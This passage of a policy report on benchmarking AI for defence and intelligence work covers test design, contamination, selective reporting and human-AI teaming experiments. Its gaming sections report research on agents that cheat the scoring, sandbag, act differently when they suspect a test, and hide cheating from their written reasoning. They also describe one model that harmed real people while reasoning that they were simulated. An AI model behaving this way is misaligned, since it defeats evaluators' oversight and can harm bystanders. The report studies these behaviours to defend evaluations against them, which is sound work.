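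Testers need more than one open model, because some companies that sell AI systems also release open models, and a test built around one company's model could favor its other products. DARPA's planned testbed for AI agents calls for reference agents based on at least ten language models. Testers should include strong, recent models, since any product looks good compared with a weak one.

A baseline can also have an unfair advantage if it helped create the test. In *GeopoliticalQA*, an old keyword-search method scored highest at finding the right passages, just ahead of much larger AI systems. The researchers did not count it as the winner because they had used it to build the benchmark. In *SALUTE*, GPT-5 scored 92 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but it had already removed those whose answer key it judged faulty, which probably raised its score.

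Human baselines show whether a system is good enough for the job, which a comparison between models cannot do. They also expose bad questions, because if experienced analysts disagree about a case, the reference answer may be wrong or the case may have no single answer. Only 32 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with people.

The main reason is the analysts' time. If the port benchmark has 200 cases and three analysts each spend 45 minutes on every case, the baseline takes 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person, before anyone marks the answers. Using 40 cases would cut the work to 90 hours. But at an average score of 80 percent, the baseline would then have a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points, too large to tell whether a system that scored 85 was better than the analysts.

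The analysts also need the same archive, search tools and time limit as the AI system. "Better than a human" could mean better than a trainee in their first week, so it makes sense to report results for trainees and experienced analysts separately. A sensible compromise is to run open models on every case and people on a random sample.

### Checking that the benchmark works

Validation should produce evidence that the benchmark is valid, reliable and able to distinguish between systems. Teams often skip validation or do only part of it. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53 percent of papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

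**Reliability** means that repeated measurements agree. Two analysts who mark the same summary should give it about the same score, and a second set of 200 port cases should produce similar results to the first. For *GeopoliticalQA*, three analysts rated the same 100 question-and-answer pairs on a three-point scale. All three gave the same rating 63 percent of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.24, partly because most ratings were at the top of the scale. The analysts disagreed mainly about whether an item was good or merely acceptable, and one was consistently stricter.

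The port team could have two analysts mark 30 trial answers and discuss every difference. If one gave Answer A full marks for reconciling conflicts, the guide would need a clearer rule about copied stories.

A benchmark's **discrimination**, its ability to tell systems apart, depends on how hard its tasks are and how many it has. In *GeopoliticalQA*, finding the right report was too easy to separate the 15 search systems, which all scored between 93 and 98 percent. Finding the exact passages separated them much better.

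In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) at the company EdgeRunner AI compared a small military model with GPT-5 on four tests. Their results show how the number of questions affects whether a benchmark can distinguish between models. At medium reasoning effort, the small model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on a cyber test of 142 questions, but chance could easily explain the gap. On a general military test of 5,000 questions, it made only 5 percent fewer errors, yet that difference was statistically significant. The same pattern of significance held at all three effort settings tested. A specialist benchmark with 142 questions may still be useful for finding gross failures, but not for choosing between two similar products.

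**Validity** is the hardest property to show because it requires several kinds of evidence. For the port assistant, experts would check that the cases cover the important parts of the work. The team would also test whether scores predict how useful analysts find the assistant over the following months. Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not just reflect an unrelated quality such as fluent writing (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these last two checks to 56 benchmarks.

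*SALUTE*'s results raise doubts about convergent validity. Park and colleagues converted their open-ended questions to multiple choice, so both formats cover the same material. Of the six ordinary small models they tested, Tulu-3-8B scored best on the open-ended questions and worst on the multiple-choice ones. The two formats evidently measure partly different abilities, and an analyst's assistant has to write answers rather than choose them from a list.

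*Mil-SCORE* has a clearer fault, which is that its ranking reflects how models work under a tight step limit more than how well they plan military operations. To limit costs, Palnitkar and colleagues gave each model ten steps to read files, inspect maps and answer. GPT-4o scored 58 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, scored 22 percent. The researchers explain that GPT-4o went straight to the tools, while Sonnet and others spent steps describing their plans and ran out. GPT-4o also scored 75 percent on the hardest questions but only 40 percent on the easiest, partly because models tried to answer the easy ones without opening the files.

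Palnitkar and colleagues found this by reading the failures, and error analysis of this kind is one of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations. The others are to:

- define what the benchmark measures;
- remove unrelated difficulties, such as an awkward answer format;
- choose tasks that represent the whole job;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- compare models statistically;
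- justify the claim that the test measures what matters.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but a less clearly valid test of "logical reasoning", which its creators also had in mind. An office could make the same mistake with a military benchmark by treating a good score on port summaries as proof of general skill in intelligence analysis.

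### Keeping the benchmark current

Maintenance keeps the test useful as missions and models change. It produces numbered versions, a record of every change and a schedule for replacing cases. The port team would add new kinds of source when analysts start to use them, and retire cases that every system solves. It would also hold some cases in reserve to replace any that leak, which is one of several defences against gaming.

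A team can go wrong by leaving the test unchanged until every system scores 95 percent, or by changing it and then comparing new scores directly with old ones. Suppose the port team replaces 50 of its 200 cases and reruns its open models on both versions. If their average falls from 60 to 55 percent, the new version is probably harder. A drop in a vendor's score from 80 to 75 percent would then not be evidence that its product had got worse. This comparison works only if the open models and their scaffold stay exactly the same.

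### Existing defence and foreign policy benchmarks

The best-known foreign policy benchmark, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote its 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In each scenario, a model has to recommend one of two or three courses of action. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions and tested seven models on them.

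The models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among those that recommended it least. When the choice was between force and no force, three models recommended force to the US and the UK more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India.

The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which model gives better advice. It measures tendencies, and an agency would have to decide which tendencies it wants. A human baseline would help, and Jensen and colleagues suggest putting the same scenarios to scholars or foreign policy officials. They have withheld the full set of questions to avoid contamination, which makes the benchmark harder for others to check.

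CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* uses the study to argue that small models, which suit military hardware, behave differently from large ones. The evidence for this is thin. Llama 3.1 8B was much more likely to recommend force than the 70B version, but so was Qwen2 72B, which is about as large as the 70B Llama.

The table compares this benchmark with five from defence and intelligence research. The last column lists what a buyer of the port assistant would still need to test.

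| Source | What the system does | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends a foreign policy action | 400 scenarios | Correct answers; long or conflicting documents |
| Solopova and colleagues | Finds and answers questions in public reports | 5,525 questions | Conflicts between reports, since each question comes from one report |
| Li and colleagues | Recommends a lawful tactical action | 136 battles since 1945 | Searching an archive and tracing claims to sources |
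| Palnitkar and colleagues | Answers questions from maps and orders | Over 100 questions; 60 used | Variety, since all come from one training scenario |
| Park and colleagues | Answers questions on doctrine and defence news | 2,638 open-ended; 973 multiple-choice | Classified procedures and most non-US doctrine |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answers questions on infantry, medicine, cyber and general military topics | 5,768 questions in four sets | Absolute scores, which the company does not publish |

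Li and colleagues' work is closest to the port task in how it treats missing and contradictory information, and Solopova and colleagues' work uses the most similar documents. Neither tests whether a system can weigh a harbour log against a copied newspaper story and report a confidence level. The models in all six papers are at least a generation old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. The test designs are more useful, and a MYSTIC DEPOT contractor could borrow from several of them.

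### Writing secret tasks

Anyone who writes a top secret test case about a port needs a clearance, access to the particular sources, knowledge of ports and some training in writing tests. A clearance doesn't guarantee access, because agencies restrict many reports to people who need them for their work. Few people meet all four requirements, and most of those who do are busy with the analysis that the AI system is supposed to support.

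Even unclassified projects have relied on a handful of experts. Three analysts rated the *GeopoliticalQA* sample, and all of them had either written the paper or were colleagues of those who had. Five practitioners checked 400 *SALUTE* questions and passed every one, but a question could fail one criterion and still pass, so the check does little to identify the weak questions. Three Army officers vetted more than 5,600 questions for EdgeRunner AI. At three minutes per question, one officer would need about 280 hours to review them all once.

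FitzGerald and colleagues label their test sets gold, silver or bronze by how much of this work experts do. In a gold set, experts write every question and answer without AI. In a silver set, AI helps with the drafting and experts check the result. No military expert has reviewed a bronze set. The 142 cyber questions are gold and the 5,000 general ones are silver, which suggests how much more expert work a gold set takes.

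An agency could write gold cases for the final comparison between bidders and use silver ones for routine checks on updates. Silver cases may be biased, because a model tends to draft the kinds of problem it already handles well.

Agencies can save experts' time by adapting old cases whose outcomes they know. An analyst might need an hour to turn a past dispute about a ship into a test case, and a day to invent one. Several offices should contribute, because a test written by three people from one office will reflect that office's habits.

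The cheaper alternative is an unclassified test with the same structure as the secret task. The *Orsa* case could stand in for a real one in which a copied report makes weak evidence look strong. All bidders could take the test, and outside experts could criticise it.

Results from the stand-in may not carry over to secret reporting. A careful reader can see that the website copied the newspaper, but two secret reports may come from the same informant, whose identity is hidden in both. Real sources may also be lying, and intercepted messages may be incomplete. Models' training data includes plenty of newspapers but presumably very few secret reports, so stand-ins will probably overstate how well models do the real task.

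Rankings can change even between public tests. The larger open model Qwen3-30B beat Park and colleagues' military model on general benchmarks, averaging 69 percent to 65, but lost 78 to 86 on the multiple-choice defence questions. The military model had an advantage on those questions because its training material and the questions came from the same kinds of document. A supplier that trains on unclassified doctrine could have a similar advantage on stand-ins and lose it on secret reports.

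An agency can check this by running the same ten or so models, preferably open ones, on both versions. If the two rankings largely match, the agency can use the stand-in to narrow twenty bidders to three, then use the scarce classified cases to choose among them. If the rankings don't match, the failures on the classified cases should show what the stand-in lacks. The port team might find, for example, that the leading model on the *Orsa* case treats two reports from one concealed informant as independent confirmation.

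## Benchmark gaming and the defences against it

Even a well-built benchmark can produce misleading scores once suppliers have a reason to do well on it. DIU's notice asks for "gaming resistance", in the words DefenseScoop quotes, but the press accounts don't define the term. Scores on the port benchmark could mislead in four ways:

- **Contamination.** A model saw the cases or their answers during training.
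- **Tuning to the test.** A supplier trains its model for the kinds of question in the test, and the gains don't carry over to the real work.
- **Selective reporting.** A supplier tries many versions and publishes only the best score.
- **Conduct by the model.** An agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, or a model behaves differently because it suspects a test.

A supplier that trains its model on a large part of the internet may include test questions in the training data without knowing it.

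### Contamination

As an illustration, suppose that a share c of the tasks has leaked and the model always gets those right. On the rest, it succeeds with its true rate p. Then

score = c + (1 − c)p.

If c is 0.2 and p is 0.6, the score is 0.68. On a 400-task benchmark, the extra 8 points are more than three standard errors, so a tester would probably take them for real ability. Repeating the runs would not help, because the model would reproduce the same memorised answers each time.

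If a fraction c of a benchmark's tasks has leaked to a model that can honestly solve a fraction p of them, the leak raises its score by c(1 − p). A 20 percent leak adds 8 points to a model that can honestly solve 60 percent of the tasks, but only 2 points to one that can solve 90 percent. Contamination therefore helps weak systems most and makes competitors look closer than they are. It can also reverse a ranking, since the first model would score 68 with the leak and beat an honest competitor that scored 66. The actual gain may be smaller, because a model may only partly remember a leaked task.

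Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (2026) gives a recent example. The company, which sells software security tools, tests whether coding agents write code that works and is secure. It removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from training. An earlier Endor Labs test used 200 tasks, so if the set is still about that size, the model had memorised answers to nearly a third of it. With those solutions removed, Fable 5.2 was no better on security than Fable 5.1, so without this check the company might have reported memorised fixes as an improvement in security.

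Deciding what counts as recall takes judgment, because some fixes are only a line or two long and a competent programmer who had never seen the published version might write the same code.

### Tuning to the test

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can gain from training on questions like those it will be tested on. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers trained models on a fixed budget, varying the share of training data that came from the Arena, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent lifted the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but brought little benefit on other tasks. The models had apparently learned what Arena users ask and which answers they like.

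Companies did not have equal access to this practice material. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company that serves its own model sees every question the site sends to it, as it would if a MYSTIC DEPOT test ran on the company's servers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and therefore an interest in its rules. This is a reason to be cautious about their criticism of the site, but less so about the training experiment.

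An office that buys a port assistant presumably wants one tuned on port reports. Tuning becomes a problem when it improves only the test score. A tester can check for this with a second set of cases, written by other people in another format. If the gain holds on those cases, the supplier has probably improved the product. Von Laszewski and colleagues warn of a similar risk with hardware, which vendors may optimise for standard benchmarks while neglecting newer problems.

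### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena also let some companies test private versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To test how much luck could raise a score, they secretly submitted two identical copies of one small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained several places in either case, and purely by chance with the identical copies.

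The effect grows with the number of tries. If a supplier tested 27 equally good versions and their chance errors were independent, the highest scorer would on average land about two standard errors above its true level. For System A in the earlier illustration, that would be about 4 points, equal to its entire lead over System B.

Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent and the inflation is smaller. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives examples in which 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the versions are. On a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a supplier with a single version needs a lead of about 1.6 standard errors, while a supplier with 27 related versions needs between 2.3 and 2.8. System A's lead was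 2.0 standard errors in the paired comparison, so it would pass if A was the only version its supplier had tried, but fail if A was the best of 27.

An outsider usually doesn't know how many versions of a model a supplier tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden tries a lead could survive, given an assumption about how similar the versions are. They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and in 391 of them the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance even if its supplier had made only one attempt. Hidden selection matters for the few leads that are larger than that.

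### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also raise its own score by satisfying the automatic check without doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this behaviour with 20,111 agents. Each agent got programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

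When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

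Small changes to the instructions also affected cheating. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A harness could encourage cheating through a harmless-looking sentence in its instructions, and testing agents one at a time could miss what they do in a team. Vaid's rates should not be read as forecasts for military software, because every task was a programming problem with a planted fault, and in most experiments the first cheat was also planted.

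*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much such conduct can inflate benchmark scores. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others found the answers in the test's own files.

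NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis's figure of 37.1 percent is a share of passes only. The dishonest passes make up about 15 percent of all runs, some fifty times NIST's rate. Different models and definitions of cheating may explain part of the gap.

More capable models will not necessarily cheat less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with ability. AISI suspects that it depends more on how each company trains its models.

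### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might act on this recognition. The model could sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on a test of ability, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

In some tests, AI models now often suspect that they are being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's testing of models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one of the tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A year earlier, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental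 models. The figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a steady rise.

A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, so the 96 percent figure alone is little evidence of whether the results were wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small experiment by the LessWrong forum member peralice (2026), measured behaviour directly. In an environment that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, as peralice acknowledges, but it suggests that a newer model can be much more sensitive to the label than its predecessor.

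Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not estimate how large the changes were or whether they made the model look better or worse. A buyer needs that information to know how much to discount a score.

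The risk is greater for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. Suspecting a test doesn't give a model the ability to reconcile a harbour log with a newspaper story, so a high score on the port cases is still evidence of skill. A low score is more ambiguous because the model might be underperforming on purpose, though a supplier competing for a contract would want to find and fix that. In a test of conduct, an agent may stay out of restricted files because it suspects a test, then open them in ordinary use.

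Bad conduct during a test deserves more weight than good conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model under test at AISI tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were part of a simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

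### What each defence stops and costs

Comparison with field results is the only measure that can reveal all four problems, but it reveals them late. Each of the other measures deals with one or two.

| Defence | Helps against | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks | Contamination and practice on the exact cases | Few people can check the tasks |
| Fresh tasks | Contamination | Experts' time; old and new scores are hard to compare |
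| Generated variants | Memorised answers | Someone must check each new answer; the format stays familiar |
| Planted markers | Undetected leaks | They miss copies that have lost the marker |
| Limits on submissions | Selective reporting | Disputes over failed runs |
| Reading logs | Exploiting the scorer | Staff time; some cheating leaves little trace |
| Comparison with field results | All four, eventually | Results come late and are harder to score |

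**Generated variants** are useful for measuring a leak as well as limiting it. In the *Orsa* case, testers could rename the ship, change the dates and make the harbour log the unreliable source. A model that can weigh evidence should do about as well as before, while one that memorised the case may repeat the old date. Suppose a model scores 68 percent on the original cases and 60 percent on variants that are equally hard. Rearranging the contamination formula gives the leaked share:

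c = (0.68 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.2.

Testers can check whether the variants are equally hard by running an open model released before the benchmark existed. That model cannot have seen either version, so its two scores should differ only by chance.

**Fresh tasks** give stronger protection, because a model cannot have been trained on cases written after its training ended. They also take much longer to prepare. If the port team replaced 50 of its 200 cases every quarter, and inventing each case took a day, one analyst would spend 200 days a year on the work. Adapting past disputes at an hour each would take 200 hours a year, but a model may have been trained on the outcome of an old dispute.

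**Planted markers** are easy to add. The usual kind is a long random string in every test file. Honest developers can search for it and drop those files from their training data, and testers can later ask a model to complete the string. If the model succeeds, the file was almost certainly in its training data, but a failure is weak evidence because someone may have copied the questions without the string. Testers can also put a few odd wrong answers in the answer key and leave those cases out of the score. A model that gives the same wrong answers has probably seen the key. If each contractor's copy has different errors, testers can also tell whose copy leaked.

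**Limits on submissions** address the problem of a company testing many versions and reporting only the best score. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and set a public cap on private versions, for example three at a time per company. In a procurement, each bidder could name one version before the final run, and the harness could keep every result. The rules would need to define a technical fault in advance, so that a supplier could not claim one to escape a bad score. A company could still try 27 versions on its own imitation of the test and submit the best, but any luck in that version's score would not carry over to the government's cases.

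**Reading logs** is the main defence against agents that exploit the scorer, because telling them not to cheat only partly works. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results on a model's abilities, and the institute's study of cheating also used an AI monitor. Kouremetis's 1,518 logs would take one person about 250 hours to read at ten minutes each. Much larger collections need software. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, which a simpler scan had flagged, for cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests.

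Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading its logs. In AISI's study, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in the reasoning they wrote while working. Log reading may catch less cheating in future, though. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

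**Comparison with field results** can expose a misleading score whatever its cause. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of models in use and simulations of deployment. The port office could do something similar by having an analyst check one in every twenty summaries against the original reports. If an assistant scored 85 percent on the benchmark but 65 percent on this sample, the office would have reason to look for a leak or tuning, though the real reports might simply be harder. Field checks take analysts' time and, unless the office runs a trial first, come too late to influence the first purchase.

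### Whether classification solves the problem

Classifying a benchmark makes it harder to game, but not impossible. Nobody can download the cases or post the answers online, and if the model runs on an air-gapped government network, the supplier doesn't automatically receive the questions. NIST gets some of this protection for unclassified tests by not publishing its data.

But a secret file can describe an event that later became public. Suppose the port team adapts a dispute from three years ago, and newspapers have since reported when the ship left. A model trained on those newspapers may give the right date without weighing the secret reports. Testers can screen for this by asking the question without the reports. If the model still answers correctly far more often than chance, the case measures the model's memory of the event.

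Contractors at the companies developing the harness and the benchmark method would probably also handle real cases if they were cleared, and so might engineers who install a supplier's model on a classified network. Without taking any documents, an engineer who notices that half the cases depend on a copied report knows what to train the next model for, and can build unclassified practice material on that theme. Access rules can keep people who see the cases away from model development, but they also shrink an already small pool of qualified staff.

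Secret tests also become less useful with reuse, because bidders learn from each competition. Even if they receive only an overall score, they can submit an altered version of their system next time and see whether the score rises. Replacing the test cases requires experts with security clearances, so an agency will be inclined to keep using the old ones.

The hardest problem is quality. Outside researchers have found many of the known faults in public benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues could review 445 of them only because the papers were open. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of 200 secret cases. A perfect system would score 95 percent, and a system could score 100 percent only by giving the same ten wrong answers as the key. A losing supplier would find those cases in a public test and complain, but it may never see them in a secret one. Faulty cases also create the situation in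 Vaid's experiments, where the honest agent fails and the one that satisfies the checker passes.

Classification does not change how a model behaves either. An air gap stops an agent from looking up answers on the web, but a top secret harness still has to keep the answer key out of the agent's reach. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions shifted cheating from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Real secret reports might look less like a test than public questions do, but on any network, a model could still recognise a test from neatly formatted cases with a marking scheme.

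An agency can reduce these weaknesses by giving a few cleared reviewers from outside the program access to the cases, the answer key and a sample of the logs. It could also retire each case after a set number of competitions. Publishing the retired cases that are unclassified or can be declassified would let outsiders look for errors that the remaining secret cases may share.

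## Testing people and AI together

Benchmarks usually test an AI system working alone, but in many military and intelligence jobs a person will read its output and decide what to do. DIU therefore wants to compare human-AI teams with "either humans or AI alone", in the words Peck quotes. To make that comparison, evaluators have to run experiments with human participants.

### The three-way experiment

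The experiment compares people working alone, the AI system working alone, and people using the system, all on comparable tasks. It produces two results:

- **Help to the human** is the team's score minus the human score.
- **True team gain** is the team's score minus the better of the two single scores.

Suppose analysts score 70 on the port benchmark, the assistant scores 80, and analysts using the assistant score 76. The help to the human is 6 points, but the true team gain is −4. A supplier could honestly advertise the 6 points, even though the assistant produced better summaries without the analysts. DIU's wording sets a harder test because the team must do better than "either", so it has to beat both the analysts alone and the assistant alone.

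For the port assistant, the office might recruit 24 analysts and write 40 cases, divided into two sets of similar difficulty. Each analyst would do one set alone and the other with the assistant. A random draw would decide which set they do with the assistant and whether they do that set first. Without the draw, enthusiasts might choose the AI and sceptics avoid it, so the result would partly reflect who was in each group. The assistant would also do all 40 cases by itself, using the same model version and archive. Markers would score every summary without knowing who or what wrote it.

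Some tools can't do the whole job alone. If a tool only finds relevant reports, testers have to compare people and AI on that part of the work, or add software that lets the tool write a full summary. Testers also need to decide what "human alone" means. Analysts who already have a good search engine should keep it during the human-alone test, or the AI will get credit for replacing a tool the office never planned to remove.

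### What experiments have found

The best-known evidence predates most of today's AI systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scoring scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). On a test where scores typically vary by 12 points, teams would score about 8 points higher than people alone and about 3 points lower than the better of people or AI alone.

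The average true gain was negative (g = −0.27) in tasks where people had to choose between fixed options and positive (g = 0.19) in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive figure came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people were better, teams outperformed both people and the AI working alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and teams scored lower than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were better than the AI, and teams outperformed both.

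Most of those experiments used simple classifiers rather than language models, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was nearly the same, with g = 0.53 for help to the human and g = −0.35 for true team gain. Only 171 of the results, about 9 percent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot be used to answer DIU's question.

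Teams did better in both respects when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, so the data may still contain some errors.

Individual studies from 2026 have had mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on how confident each was gave an accuracy of 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even perfect choices would have added only about 9 points. The model was also about as confident in its wrong answers as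 in its right ones, which made it hard to tell when to use the human answer instead.

Xu and colleagues then took questions on which the model was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Scores rose by 10 points, mostly because people accepted correct suggestions. Scores did not improve significantly on questions the AI got wrong. People and the AI together scored 0.6 points higher than the AI alone, a difference of less than one of the 122 questions. The participants were paid volunteers recruited through a website, and trained analysts might catch more errors.

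*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found a much larger benefit when people could talk with the model. It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. People alone scored 55.5 percent and GPT-4o alone scored 71 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points, and these teams also outscored GPT-4o alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39 percent alone but still raised people's scores by about 16 points.

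The same analysis gave a very different result for an older experiment, in which people received fixed AI advice and could not ask about it. Teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation with the AI may therefore help people notice its errors, although the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. If conversation does help, interface design could determine whether a military team passes DIU's test.

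| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Help to the human | True team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port summaries (illustration) | 70 | 80 | 76 | +6 | −4 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Questions GPT-5-mini was unsure of | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 | +9.9 | +0.6 |

Business tasks have also given mixed results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), human-AI teams that decided how much stock to order scored 0.53, about 10 percent above the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The "human alone" had advice from a conventional planning algorithm, which is probably closer to real work than having no software. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining the best human's and the best model's predictions about new ventures. But the human and the model predicted separately, so the result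 is weak evidence about how well they would work together.

People may still be better than AI at intelligence analysis. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said in November 2026 that automated analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). He was much more positive about AI that recognises targets. If both judgments are right, the earlier pattern would predict a true team gain for analysis and perhaps a loss for target recognition. These are one official's impressions, so an office would still have to measure the effects.

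### The Air Force's battle-planning experiments

The closest military precedent is the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, companies write planning software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat, and the managers try it in a simulation. The published results come mostly from Air Force officials and press releases, which give few details of the scoring.

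In DASH 1, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers decided what they could do about something they had detected, such as attack it or rescue it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. With the software, decisions took about a seventh of the time and errors were about as common, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Since everyone worked without the software first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

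DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Officials have given very different figures for how much faster the AI tools were than human staff. A general said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the AI tools about 120 times faster in total time, or 400 times faster per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave a figure of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Neither article explains the difference.

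The general also said that some of the plans would not work, for subtle reasons such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Ohlund said that error rates were similar to people's, and that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Two companies each produced over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, far more than a battle manager could check. The software ranked the options, so a test should focus mainly on the few at the top. It should also count the time a person needs to check them, which the eight seconds presumably do not include.

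In DASH 3, in September 2025, operators from the US, Canada and the UK planned air strikes, moved aircraft from a damaged base and protected a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were valid. The software took under a minute, and the best tool's plans were 97 percent valid.

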